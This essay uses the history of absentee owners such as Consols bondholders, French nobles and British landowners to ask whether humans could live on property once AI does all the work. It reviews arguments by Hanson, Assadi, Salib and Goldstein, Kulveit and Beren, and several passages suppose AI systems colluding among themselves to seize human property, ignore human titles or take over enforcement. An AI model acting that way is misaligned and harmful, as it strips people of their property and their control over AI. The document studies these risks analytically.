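# Landlords, bondholders and other owners who kept their income without running their assets

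## What it means to own an asset without running it

An absentee owner holds the legal title to an asset and takes income from it, but leaves someone else to run it. Landlords who lived far from their estates were absentee owners, and so is anyone today whose pension is in an index fund. The arrangement is old, and for a long time it interested mainly economic historians and critics of landlords, but lately it has also become relevant to artificial intelligence. If AI systems one day do all the productive work, most people may earn little or nothing from work, and some writers on AI expect them to live on what they own instead. Nobody can test in advance whether that would last. The closest evidence is the record of people who have already lived this way, some of them for generations, and of what kept others paying them.

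### A bondholder in 1850

In 1850, an investor with £3,000 in Consols, the largest issue of British government debt, received 3% a year, or £90, half on January 5 and half on July 5. That holding was close to the 1848 average of £3,088 across 120,392 accounts, according to *Financialization of the early Victorian economy and the London Stock Exchange* (Odlyzko, 2016). The debt had no end date. The government could pay it off at face value, but the holder could not demand repayment and could only sell the claim to another investor.

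The owner did almost nothing for this £90. The holding was an entry in a ledger at the Bank of England, so there was no certificate to look after. According to The Spectator (1921), the Bank sent no dividends by post until 1878, so somebody had to go and collect the money. The Bank's clerks did the rest of the work. A writer for Household Words, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited, toured the Bank in the summer of 1850 and found nine hundred clerks, who were paid a total of £130,000 a year and filled three hundred new account-books a week. Those numbers cover all the Bank's business, including banknotes, and not only the debt. The government, not the bondholders, paid for keeping the debt ledgers.

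Taxpayers paid the interest. Since 1787 the government had made its debt payments from the Consolidated Fund, a single account funded by taxes, and Consols alone cost it about £11 million a year. The money went to a fairly small group. In 1867 The Spectator reported that fewer than 127,000 persons had held the entire national debt in 1865, and suspected that many of the "persons" were corporations.

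If the British government had stopped paying interest on its bonds, bondholders could not have appealed to anyone outside the British state. Parliament had promised the interest by statute and also controlled the taxes that funded it, so the body that could compel payment was more or less the body that owed the money. Bondholders still received their interest, although their formal protection seems very weak.

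The bondholder in this story was an absentee owner. She was also a rentier, someone who lives mainly on rent, interest or dividends, if the £90 was most of what she lived on. A busy banker with £3,000 in Consols was an absentee owner but not a rentier. A landlord who lived on rents but picked the tenants and ordered the repairs was a rentier but not an absentee. The operator is whoever runs the asset day to day. Here the operators were the clerks and, in a wider sense, the officials who collected the taxes. On a landed estate the operator might be a steward, an agent or a tenant farmer, and in the AI case it would be an AI system. The enforcer is whoever can compel payment or restore possession. Here it was Parliament, but elsewhere it has been a court, a foreign power or the bank that holds a fund's securities in custody.

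### Title, income, control and share

Many lawyers and economists treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights and powers, though people usually talk of it as one thing that a person either has or lacks. In *Entitlements to Things in a Complex World* (2023), the legal scholar Henry Smith traces the bundle view to the American legal realists of the early twentieth century and finds that it mostly leaves out how the parts relate to each other. Those relations matter because, although an owner can lose one part and keep the rest, the loss may well make the next part easier to lose.

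Four parts of ownership matter to an owner who does no work, and British government debt provides an example of each being lost while the other three remained.

- Title is the legal claim. In 1853 William Gladstone, then in charge of the Treasury, abolished some small annuities that the old South Sea Company administered, and their holders had to accept either cash or new securities. They lost the old claim, but could use the cash to buy another income much like it.
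- Income is what the claim really yields. In 1844 the government converted four annuities paying 3.5% into one paying 3.25%. Someone with £3,000 of the stock went from £105 a year to £97.50, and still had a perpetual claim on the state.
- Control is the say over how the asset is used. Anyone who lent to the Treasury gave this up on the first day. Bondholders as such had no say in what the government bought with their money, and could not call it back if they disapproved.
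- Share is the owner's part of all wealth. Government debt made up about 70% of the nominal value of securities quoted on the London Stock Exchange in 1853, and under 15% by the end of the century. A family could hold on to every pound of its stock through those decades and still slip a long way down.

The last example is a rough one because quoted securities are only part of a country's wealth. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) points to a bigger case, in which industrialists began the industrial revolution with far less than the landowning class and rapidly overtook it in effective wealth without needing to take anybody's land.

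An owner's share of total income is also the easiest of the four to lose without noticing, because the checks keep arriving. If she spends all her income and it stays flat while the economy grows 3% a year, her share halves in about 23 years. At 30% growth, which some people think AI could bring, it halves in under three years.

### The claim about AI

This history matters because of a claim about the future, which is roughly that AI systems and robots will do all the work, while people live on the returns from owning them or owning the companies, land and machines that the AI systems and robots run. As owners, the claim goes, people will also keep the final say over what the economy is for. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi accepts that humans could become pure rentiers, whom AI systems would have no need to hire. The economist Robin Hanson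 has compared people in that position to retirees.

The economics of the claim got its fullest airing in December 2025 from the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the way a country's income divides. One part goes to workers as wages. The rest, the capital share, goes to whoever owns the buildings, machines, land and companies:

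capital share = (return per unit of capital × amount of capital) ÷ total income

In rich countries, the share of income going to owners of capital has historically moved between 20% and 40%, even though the rich save more than the poor and keep adding to their capital. Trammell and Patel argue that the share hasn't kept climbing because capital has always needed workers. A carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As hammers pile up, the return on each one falls, while the carpenter's time becomes more valuable. If the amount of capital doubles and the return on each unit falls by more than half, owners as a group end up with less income than before. Economists call capital and labor "gross complements" when things work this way.

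Full automation would remove this brake. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. Robots can then build and staff the next factory, so an extra robot stays useful however many there already are. In that world, they write, "the share of total income paid to robot-owners will rise to 1." Wages could still be very high in absolute terms, but they would be a vanishing fraction of an enormous total.

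Trammell has since been more cautious. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, he called automation's effect on the overall capital share "ambiguous", because people want some things, such as ballet, from other people. If machine-made goods became so plentiful that people wanted few more of them, spending could shift to dancers, and labor's share might hold up. Trammell doubts that it will. A Mongolian of several centuries ago, asked to imagine great wealth, might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest on singers. Instead, new goods kept appearing, and spending on singers stayed tiny.

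Even if the capital share does go to 1, that would not determine who the owners are. Many people today own nothing that would support them. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt on balance, that 42% hold no stocks, and that the richest 1% have more than half of the publicly traded stock held by American households. A large part of the population could therefore live as owners only through redistribution. Trammell and Patel expect that, without a steep tax on capital, nearly everything will end up with those who start out richest and save the most, or with their heirs.

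Humans might also stop being the owners. Trammell and Patel say they aim to work out what follows if Thomas Piketty's account of inequality, in which fortunes compound across generations, comes true in an automated economy. Patel later said that they had taken no position on whether human property rights would survive. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agreed that their conclusion follows from their premises, but said the unstated premises include that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone respects private property indefinitely, however large the fortunes get. He thinks neither is likely. The conclusion that owners get almost everything therefore depends on human property titles holding, and the disagreement is over whether they will.

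Discussions of ownership often move quickly from receiving income to being in charge. In his one-line summary of his essay with Trammell, Patel describes the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". But the argument about the capital share is about income, and it would hold even if the owners never made a decision. In a note, Trammell and Patel themselves sketch an economy where the state owns all the capital and private individuals get regular cash, vote, and choose what to buy, but decide nothing about production. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes another blogger's similar best case for the future, a "much richer Norway" where everyone lives well off what AI produces and hardly anyone can affect the wider world. Those people would have kept their income and lost control, much as the Consols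 holder did, except that the Consols holder agreed to it.

### Why owners who did nothing are the right test

Most rich people in history did more than own things. A medieval baron led armed men, a mill owner ran the mill, and a merchant knew which captains to trust. We can learn little about property rights from a mill owner who kept his mill for forty years, because the workers and lenders may have needed someone who could run it. The baron kept his land partly because it was dangerous to try to take it. People in a fully automated economy would have neither advantage. Trammell and Patel expect even a talent for investing to stop mattering eventually, because everyone with the same budget will be able to buy the same AI advice. The useful comparison is therefore with owners who had legal title to their assets and contributed nothing else.

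Holders of British government debt come fairly close to owning an asset without any part in running it. The South Sea Company's clerks often recorded the occupation or status of its annuity holders, and Odlyzko mentions a banker, a retired naval officer and a "spinster". An unmarried woman in 1850 could not vote, sit in Parliament or hold a command. Many holders also did little to watch over their property. When Gladstone's repayment fell due in April 1854, holders had known the date for a year and would earn no interest by waiting, but about a third of those owed cash had not collected it by the end of May. The Court of Chancery, which held the largest balance for numerous trusts, took two and a half weeks to come for its money.

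Even the spinster's case is ambiguous. She held the same stock as the banker, on the same terms, so a government that stopped paying one would probably have had to stop paying both. Her £90 may have been safe because of the banker's influence rather than any respect for her title. Similar doubts apply to many idle owners, which makes their history harder to interpret.

Asking the same four questions about each case helps sort the cases. Who ran the asset? Who enforced the claim? What power did the owners hold, either personally or through others with the same kind of claim? What could the operators have done instead of paying?

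How easily the people who manage an asset could keep its income for themselves depends on the asset. A clerk at the Bank of England could try to falsify an entry, and the Bank guarded against fraud by requiring its clerks to know personally anyone who made a transfer. But even acting together, the clerks could not have taken over the income from the national debt, because a ledger produces nothing and the money came from taxes that other people collected. A tenant farmer could have kept the income from his land much more easily. He was already on the land and knew how to work it, and the harvest would have been just as good if the landlord's claim had disappeared overnight. An AI system that ran the factories would be in a position more like the farmer's.

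## The case that shared law protects owners who do nothing

The most hopeful view of idle owners is that AI systems could keep the income from the factories they ran, but would still have good reasons to go on paying the owners. On this view, idle owners are safe because they hold their property under the same law as everyone else, and anyone who violates one group's rights under that law makes all property less secure, including their own.

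### Humans as retirees

Robin Hanson has defended a version of this view since at least 2009, when he published the blog post "Prefer Law to Values". His book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies it to a future in which computer emulations of human brains, or "ems", do nearly all the work. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson writes that a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person, and that wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em. All humans would have to retire. But the em economy would have grown out of things that humans owned, so as a group they could hold land, stocks, bonds and patents, and get richer fast.

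Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans will become "the retirees of this new world". People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, he argues, because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and because most people have personal ties to someone who is retired. He thinks people underrate the first reason. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought that only empathy stopped the rest of us from robbing retirees, or from invading Mexico.

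Hanson himself points out a weakness in the comparison, which is that workers today expect to grow old, while ems don't expect to become human. He answers that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. An em's useful career might last a century of its own experience, which takes about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. Many retired ems would therefore soon share human retirees' interest in keeping retirees' property safe.

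Some people who hold this view think the owners would also stay in charge. On Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginalized. He wrote that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, even if none of them ever ran a company. In a later exchange on Econlib, he asked whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars. But those shareholders can replace the board only because courts, banks and police will recognize the new one, so their control depends on enforcement, just as their income does.

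Hanson promises less than Caplan's comparison suggests. His hope applies only if ems and humans share a legal and financial system, or use closely connected ones, and keep many social ties. When Caplan objected that even a small risk from each generation of ems would add up quickly, Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is "quite different from 'don't worry'". The em era might last only a year or two, and he could say little about what would follow.

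### The fear of being next

Assadi works out the economic reason in more detail in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, and wants advanced AI systems to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things. Assadi's aim is to prevent a violent robot revolt, but the argument also applies to idle owners because it doesn't require people to be useful.

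The argument begins with coordination games, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Drivers hardly care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. A focal point is the option that everyone expects everyone else to choose, and Assadi thinks secure property is one. If people agree on who owns which house, nobody has to search for an empty one every evening. A restaurant owner who expects to keep the profits also has a reason to clean the floors.

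If a powerful group takes everything from a weaker one, every other owner has to wonder who will be next. Those owners work and invest less, so the takers find less to buy, even if nobody ever touches the takers' own property. AI systems that owned shares or land would have the same worries, which would give them a reason to leave human owners alone even if they had no use for human labor and no affection for people.

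The argument doesn't require AI systems to share human values. Assadi doubts that respect for property is a human instinct. Hunter-gatherers generally expect a good hunter to share the kill, and sometimes murder one who keeps refusing. If people learned to respect property because it was useful, AI systems might do the same.

Under the proposal, people would have to give up ownership of AI systems that have rights, because those systems can't be anyone's property. On AXRP, Assadi compared this to the end of slavery and said that people could still own land, data centers and companies.

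The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems still doing useful work might decide that only useless owners lose their property, and that they themselves are safe. Assadi replied by dividing AI systems into weak, medium and strong. Weak systems may be useful today, but newer models will eventually make them obsolete. A weak system living on its savings will then be in the same position as a human, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that useless owners can lose everything. Strong systems may never be at risk, but they would suffer if the others went on what Assadi calls a "general strike", or demanded higher wages to make up for the risk of losing their property.

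Filan replied that the strong systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy whatever the strong ones hoped to take. They did not settle how hard future computers would be to break. The reply about obsolescence also works only if AI keeps improving after people have stopped being useful. A final, best generation of AI would have no successors to fear, unless its members also wanted to retire.

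A single AI could also reason that one more theft won't change the general rule. People can reason the same way, which is why societies have police. Taking the property of all humans would probably require many AI systems to act together, and each could see that they were setting a precedent.

### Alaska, Amazon and Hyderabad

Assadi's main example is Alaska. Property there is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the biggest reason nobody tries this is that it would wreck confidence in everyone else's property, though some Americans also care about Alaskans. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921 as a warning. The Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. By his figures,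 industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

Neither case is much like an idle owner's. Russia was fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the grain and ran the factories. A peasant who expects to lose the next harvest plants less, but a bondholder who loses her interest has no production to cut back. Alaskans differ from idle owners because they also work, vote and elect two senators.

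The weaker side can keep its property despite a large gap in ability. A man who sells ice cream on a beach might not understand Amazon's corporate structure even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his property. Assadi thinks the man is safe because he and Amazon grew up within the same property system. That seems partly right, but the system is also enforced by a government stronger than Amazon. If AI systems also staffed the courts and the police, human owners would be relying on those systems to restrain themselves.

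Conquest provides closer examples, because the stronger side could have taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Hyderabad's royals lost theirs only in 1948, soon after the British left and a new government took over. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. Assadi argues that keeping a recognized Aztec king made the place easier to run. That limits what we can learn from the case about idle owners, since a king who helps a conqueror govern is doing a job.

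Assadi accepts that people who seize others' property sometimes gain from it. The clearest case is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the islanders shared no legal system with the British settlers and had no authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate. Thomas Jefferson's policy toward American Indians is a more awkward case for a landlord. Jefferson wanted tribes such as the Cherokees to take up modern farming, which might require only a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls "a semi-coerced sale". Assadi thinks this was economically rational, though not necessarily just. The argument therefore applies mostly to total expropriation, and taking nine-tenths of an owner's property may frighten other owners much less than taking all of it.

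### When taking would pay

A small calculation makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Assadi gives no formula, and the one below is only an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose the takers would gain T. They already own wealth of A, and the taking adds q to the chance that they later lose it. They also lose D in trade, because their victims or other frightened owners stop dealing with them. Taking then pays only if

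T > qA + D

Let total wealth be 1,000, and set D at zero, so that people do no work and no other AI systems go on strike.

| Human wealth (T) | AI wealth (A) | Added risk (q) | Expected loss (qA) | Does taking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 20% | 180 | No |
| 100 | 900 | 5% | 45 | Yes |
| 10 | 990 | 5% | 49.5 | No |
| 10 | 990 | 0.5% | 4.95 | Yes |

When people own a tenth of everything, AI systems hold back only if they think taking it would add more than about 11% to their own risk. When people own 1%, an added risk of just over 1% is enough to deter them. People are therefore safer when they own less, because AI systems would gain less by taking their share and have more of their own to lose.

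Owning 1% of an enormous economy could still be a fortune for people who only want to live on their dividends, but it offers little hope that ownership will keep people in charge. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn. The argument therefore supports the view that owners will keep their title and, to a lesser extent, their income, but not their share of all property. It is strongest when people own too little to control much.

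However, the added risk may fall as the human share shrinks. If people own less and have less in common with other owners, those owners may be less likely to see the seizure of human property as a threat to their own. In the last row of the table, the added risk has fallen to 0.5%, and seizing the human share is profitable again.

A also stands for the takers' own wealth, which may be much less than the wealth of all AI systems. A group of poor AI systems with 20 between them would risk only 4 to gain 10, even if taking the 10 added 20% to their risk. Richer AI systems would then have a reason to stop them. Assadi suggests that AI systems might police one another in this way, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. The United States didn't, and Andrew Jackson's government later removed the Cherokees.

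### Where Assadi expects the argument to fail

One of three other rules that Assadi says could replace the present system of property is that a single AI owns everything. If that AI can do all it needs by itself, nobody is left to frighten or to go on strike, so q and D are both zero. Assadi's personal guess is that a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, has a 5–10% chance of happening. His estimate is low because such an explosion would have to rely on existing chips and AI-generated data. On AXRP he also guessed that the overall risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is 5–10% if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

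Another rule allows only AI systems with superhuman coordination skills to own property. Property rights help owners who can't fully trust each other, so systems that could always reach and keep agreements might not need them. AI systems may well coordinate better than any steward or tenant did, but Assadi doubts they will always reach and keep agreements, because even perfectly rational parties hide information and struggle to commit to future actions.

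The remaining possibility is that AI systems keep property rights for themselves and deny them to humans. Assadi thinks this is unlikely if people and AI systems have worked together for a long time, because most conflicts would then be between groups that include both. Denying rights to AI systems would make the line between them and humans more obvious. He notes that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people in general.

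*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument. A person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours, without trusting each other any less. If so, q could be close to zero even if there were many AI systems that all owned property and none was dominant.

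This seems the most serious of the three problems because it doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability. Human owners may have some protection, though. Unlike hens, people have held legal title. AI systems would have bought much of their property from people, and a buyer's title is usually only as good as the seller's. People and AI systems might also hold shares in the same companies, much as the spinster and the banker held the same government stock. But a share register lists every holder by name, and whoever controls it could cancel only the human entries.

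### Trade and obedience

Unlike Assadi, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AI systems will want something from people. They model humans and AI systems as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can either attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

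Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one version of the model, people exploit AI systems but treat them well enough that they get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. But Salib and Goldstein show that this peace is fragile. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, people do better by ignoring the AI systems, which gets them 3,000. To keep the systems obedient, people would have to give up at least 1,000, which would leave them with less than 3,000.

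Salib and Goldstein's solution is ordinary commerce. An AI system might develop a cancer cure in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that deal. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. Both sides gain from each small trade and can keep trading, but they can fight a decisive war only once, so given enough time the gains from trade exceed anything an attacker could seize. People might have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every task, because an AI system's time could become too valuable to spend on minor jobs.

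In the formula above, this is a large D. It protects workers fairly well, since a dead worker can't produce anything. It gives less protection to owners who do nothing. In an interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib's example of a trade is people selling time on a cluster of chips, which is a kind of rent. An AI system that seized the chips could keep using them without paying. Salib agrees that the prisoner's dilemma disappears if an AI system is strong enough to have nothing to fear from a fight, though the system might still lose something by giving up trade.

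Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has suggested that money could survive without relying on fear or trade. AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, and future AI systems might follow the spirit of these specifications, which would include serving users and obeying the law. Nobody would then have to persuade AI systems to respect property. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite the specification secretly would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. The new economy would grow out of the old one, partly because the people in charge would already be rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. Alexander presents this as one of several possible futures and doesn't claim that today's models follow their specifications reliably.

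Idle owners would then be in roughly the same position as holders of Consols in 1850, dependent on an enforcer that could stop paying them but had reasons not to. AI systems that obey the law would protect idle owners only as long as the law did. Alexander expects even the richest owners to rank below the few people who control the AI.

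## The case that titles last only as long as their holders have power

The Consols holder's title was an entry in the Bank of England's ledger. A shareholder's title today is usually a row in a database run by a company or a state. The shareholder gets paid only if somebody acts on that row, and critics of the hopeful view think its defenders take for granted that somebody will. The critics make two independent claims. One is that people lose their titles once they lose the power to defend them. The other is that owners can keep all their titles and still end up with a tiny share of the economy and no say over it.

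### Who acts on the database

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made the first claim in February 2026, in a critique of how economists write about advanced AI. Economists usually assume that property rights exist and that someone enforces them. Kulveit regards this as an assumption about government, because a state can protect titles only if it has more force than anyone who might defy it, can identify rule-breakers, and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Totalitarian, communist and colonial governments have often been unwilling to do so, even though everyone involved was human.

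According to Zvi's summary, Kulveit expects the human shares of capital and useful fighting ability to fall toward zero. Threats from humans would then stop working, and people would lose control of the state. They might still have their titles at that point, but AI systems would decide whether to honor them.

Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing reliance on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. The comparison is a little unfair to the other side, because Assadi argues that AI systems, unlike the sea, would have property of their own to worry about.

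Zvi also thinks AI systems could respect each other's titles and still take ours, and might band together to take them if people weren't losing their wealth fast enough. He says this has often happened to groups with much of the wealth but little power, though he names no cases. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* gives a simple reason to expect it. People wouldn't be parties to the agreements AI systems made among themselves.

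Those agreements might not need a general rule against theft. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, AI systems may be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can check their honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trust. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

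The same website describes an imaginary city where the law gives most of the property to mice. The mice make choices by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. It seems safe to predict that the humans would eventually stop obeying, though nobody could predict when. The problem with such a prediction is that it has no deadline. An owner who keeps her title for 150 years after losing her power has done very well, but someone who accepts the argument can still say that she will lose it.

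People could also end these titles. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson calls it implausible that such capable AI would still obey people and the property laws of 2025. But he expects that people would change their ideas about property too if AI made everything abundant, and he questions whether it would matter who owns the robots if every material want were met.

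### Nobles who stopped governing

The idea that owners need more than a title is much older than AI. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, first published in 1856, Alexis de Tocqueville tried to explain why the French had revolted against feudal rights that were lighter than their neighbors'. In most German states in 1788, a peasant could not leave the lord's estate, and in some places he owed the lord three days' work a week. French peasants had long been free to move, buy and sell.

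Tocqueville gave two main reasons. French peasants had become landowners, and their lords had stopped governing them. His evidence for the second came from administrative records, which showed that the parish officers who assessed the taxes, repaired the church and built the schools answered to the central government. The lord neither chose nor supervised them. Nobles still had some courts, but treated them mainly as a source of income.

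French lords kept their income. A lord could charge a fee whenever land in his manor changed hands, make peasants pay to use his mill and winepress, and collect perpetual dues that the peasants had no right to buy out. Some of these payments had grown. Many of the richest lords also lived away from their estates. Tocqueville checked the registers of a tax that people paid where they lived, and found that the great nobles lived in Paris.

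Tocqueville argued that while lords kept order and ran the courts, peasants put up with the dues much as people accept taxes. Once royal officials did that work, a peasant seemed to be paying his neighbors for nothing. England had some of the same charges, but the English hardly noticed them because landowners there still administered the countryside. In Germany, revolutionary feeling spread fastest along the Rhine, where peasants owned land and lived almost as freely as in France.

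These comparisons hold the dues roughly constant, but they can't separate Tocqueville's two causes, because the angriest peasants both owned land and had escaped their lords. Tocqueville thought tenants would have cared much less, because they could subtract a charge such as the tithe from their rent. The French nobles also collected their dues long after they had stopped governing, so even if owners who lose power eventually lose their titles, it can take a long time.

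The Revolution doesn't fit easily with Assadi's argument about the fear of being next. It abolished the feudal dues, and the new government sold the Church's land and much of the nobles'. When Tocqueville looked at records of the sales, he found that people who already owned land had bought most of it, so any such fear didn't stop them from buying. The revolutionaries didn't see themselves as enemies of property. In *Property and Creative Work*, the English economic historian R. H. Tawney (1920) pointed out that French Jacobins believed in the sanctity of private property as firmly as English Tories did. Zvi expects something similar of AI systems.

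### Owners without a function

Tawney, a socialist, thought that the owners of his time were in a similar position to the French nobles. The usual defense of property was that people should keep what their work produces, which made sense when farmers and craftsmen owned their land and tools. By 1920, he argued, most property by value was in things like shares, ground rents and mineral royalties, which paid their owners for other people's work. One of his examples is an owner who received £50,000 a year from minerals he had "neither discovered nor developed nor worked but only owned". Tawney thought such owners were in danger, writing that "few functionless aristocracies have survived", although few working ones had fallen.

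He offered more evidence that these incomes were unearned than that they would end. He cited figures given to the Coal Industry Commission for a single quarter, when the cost of producing a ton of coal ranged from $3.12 to $12 from mine to mine, and the profit from nothing to $4.12. Shareholders in the better mines were collecting a surplus that came partly from richer seams. That surplus may have been unfair, but the figures don't show that shareholders were about to lose it.

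A better argument for Tawney's prediction is his list of things that people used to own, including other human beings, roads, ferries, judicial offices and army commissions. Whenever someone proposed to abolish one of these, the owners protested that it would destroy an institution on which thrifty people depended. Those titles were abolished, and property in general survived. But Tawney also believed that, in a free market, functionless property tends to absorb property that its owners work with, because property of the latter kind has "less resisting power". If he was right, idleness did not weaken owners much, at least for a while.

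Tocqueville and Tawney wrote mostly about owners' usefulness, while Kulveit writes mostly about force. A useless landlord may be quite safe if he has a private army, and a skilled slave may own nothing despite being very useful. In a fully automated economy, human owners might be neither useful nor able to defend their property by force.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes expected idle investors to keep their titles but eventually earn almost nothing from them. He argued that investors can charge interest because capital is scarce, just as landlords can charge rent because land is scarce, but that people can always build more capital. If the state kept investment high enough for long enough, the return on a machine would fall until it covered little more than wear, risk, and the cost of skill and supervision. Keynes thought this could happen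 within one or two generations. He called it the "euthanasia of the rentier" and counted it as an advantage that it would need no revolution.

Keynes's argument that rentiers would disappear was mainly theoretical, though he thought the change was already under way in Britain. It depends on demand for capital being "strictly limited". If Trammell and Patel are right that full automation would remove that limit, rentiers would survive. Landlords might survive either way, since Keynes accepted that land could stay scarce.

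In 1923 Keynes argued that working people would never hand over more than a certain part of what they produced to bondholders, and that governments usually escaped excessive debts by letting money lose its value. He estimated that the First World War and the inflation that came with it had wiped out about half the real value of fixed money claims in England and virtually all of it in Germany, even though German investors still held their bonds.

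### Keeping every title and still losing

Beren's 2024 essay describes a peaceful loss, in which industrialists overtook the landowners. Britain's landed class fits this description best, because nobody overthrew it. The landowners started from a very strong position, with a firm hold on politics and most of the country's capital when canals, railways and factories needed huge investments.

Beren's explanation is that the new capital belonged to other people from the start, and that landowners couldn't charge enough for what they did own. Farm yields were fairly stable, so a landlord knew roughly what a tenant could pay and could take nearly all the surplus as rent. But the landlord didn't know what a factory might earn on a particular site, and the industrialist did. Landlords also competed with each other, so the industrialist paid something like the market rent and kept the rest. Beren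 expects people to have the same problem with independent AI systems. Even if people began with all the capital, they couldn't charge each AI exactly what it could pay, so the AI systems would keep a little, invest it and grow richer.

A small leak is enough in the long run. If 1% of all value goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share after n rounds is

share = 0.99ⁿ

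Established owners who lose 1% of their share each round have about 90% of it left after 10 rounds, just under 50% after 69, and less than a tenth after 230. Beren thinks that they actually capture less than half of the value, and capturing exactly half would halve their share every round.

How worrying this is depends on the length of a round, which Beren doesn't fix, except to say that rounds pass more quickly when growth is fast. It also matters whether newcomers get 1% of everything or only 1% of what is new. Suppose, as an illustration, that the original owners keep what they have and reinvest all their gains, but lose a part L of the growth on their capital to newcomers. If the whole economy grows at a yearly rate g, then

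next year's share = this year's share × (1 + (1 − L)g) ÷ (1 + g)

| Part of growth lost to newcomers (L) | Years to lose half the share at 3% growth | Years to lose half the share at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,380 | about 300 |
| 10% | about 238 | about 30 |
| 50% | about 47 | under 6 |

On these assumptions, a leak of 1% hardly matters, but a leak of 50%, which is closer to what Beren considers realistic, matters a great deal, especially if AI makes growth much faster. Owners who spent part of their income would fall behind sooner. But the owners wouldn't feel poor. In the fastest case in the table, their wealth still grows by 15% a year, so it doubles about every five years while their share of the economy halves in under six.

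One could reply that the aristocrats were just bad investors. If they had sold or mortgaged their land and bought a piece of every new business, their wealth could have grown as fast as the economy. People today could try the same with index funds.

Beren answers that nobody can really buy a piece of everything. Index funds mostly hold established companies, and in an economic upheaval most of the growth happens in new ones. An outsider can't invest in every startup in Silicon Valley, let alone the world. Investing through a pension fund comes close, but it means paying a string of middlemen. The best new businesses may not need outside money. Many early industrialists took out a small loan to buy one factory or mine, then used the profits to buy the next.

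That seems right about cotton mills and websites, but it is less convincing for businesses that need enormous sums before they earn anything, because their founders have to sell more of the company to outsiders. The size of the leak may therefore depend on how much the new kinds of capital cost to build.

The aristocracy's decline differs from the one humanity might face, because the newcomers who overtook the landowners were people and humanity as a whole lost nothing. AI would dilute the human share only if AI systems kept wealth and reinvested it for their own purposes. Beren accepts this, and wants to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. One reader of the essay objected that if AI systems were loyal to their owners, people would be like aristocrats with a matching share of the industrialists working for them, and could keep most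 of their capital, at least if nobody used violence. The objection is strong, but it assumes that the AI systems will stay loyal.

People could lose practical control of the economy while they still own most of it. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who owns a little of everything has little reason to study any one firm. Beren argues that in practice shareholders can do little more than stop the worst abuses. Managers that were smarter and faster than their shareholders would widen the gap in knowledge and weaken shareholders' control further.

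Beren doesn't expect this to make people miserable. A minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. Some landed families also stayed very rich, especially those with estates in London.

### Where the two views disagree

In another remark that Zvi quotes, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says property has certainly not been robust to changes this large in the past. Assadi interprets the history differently. Much of the disagreement is about four points that historical evidence can help resolve.

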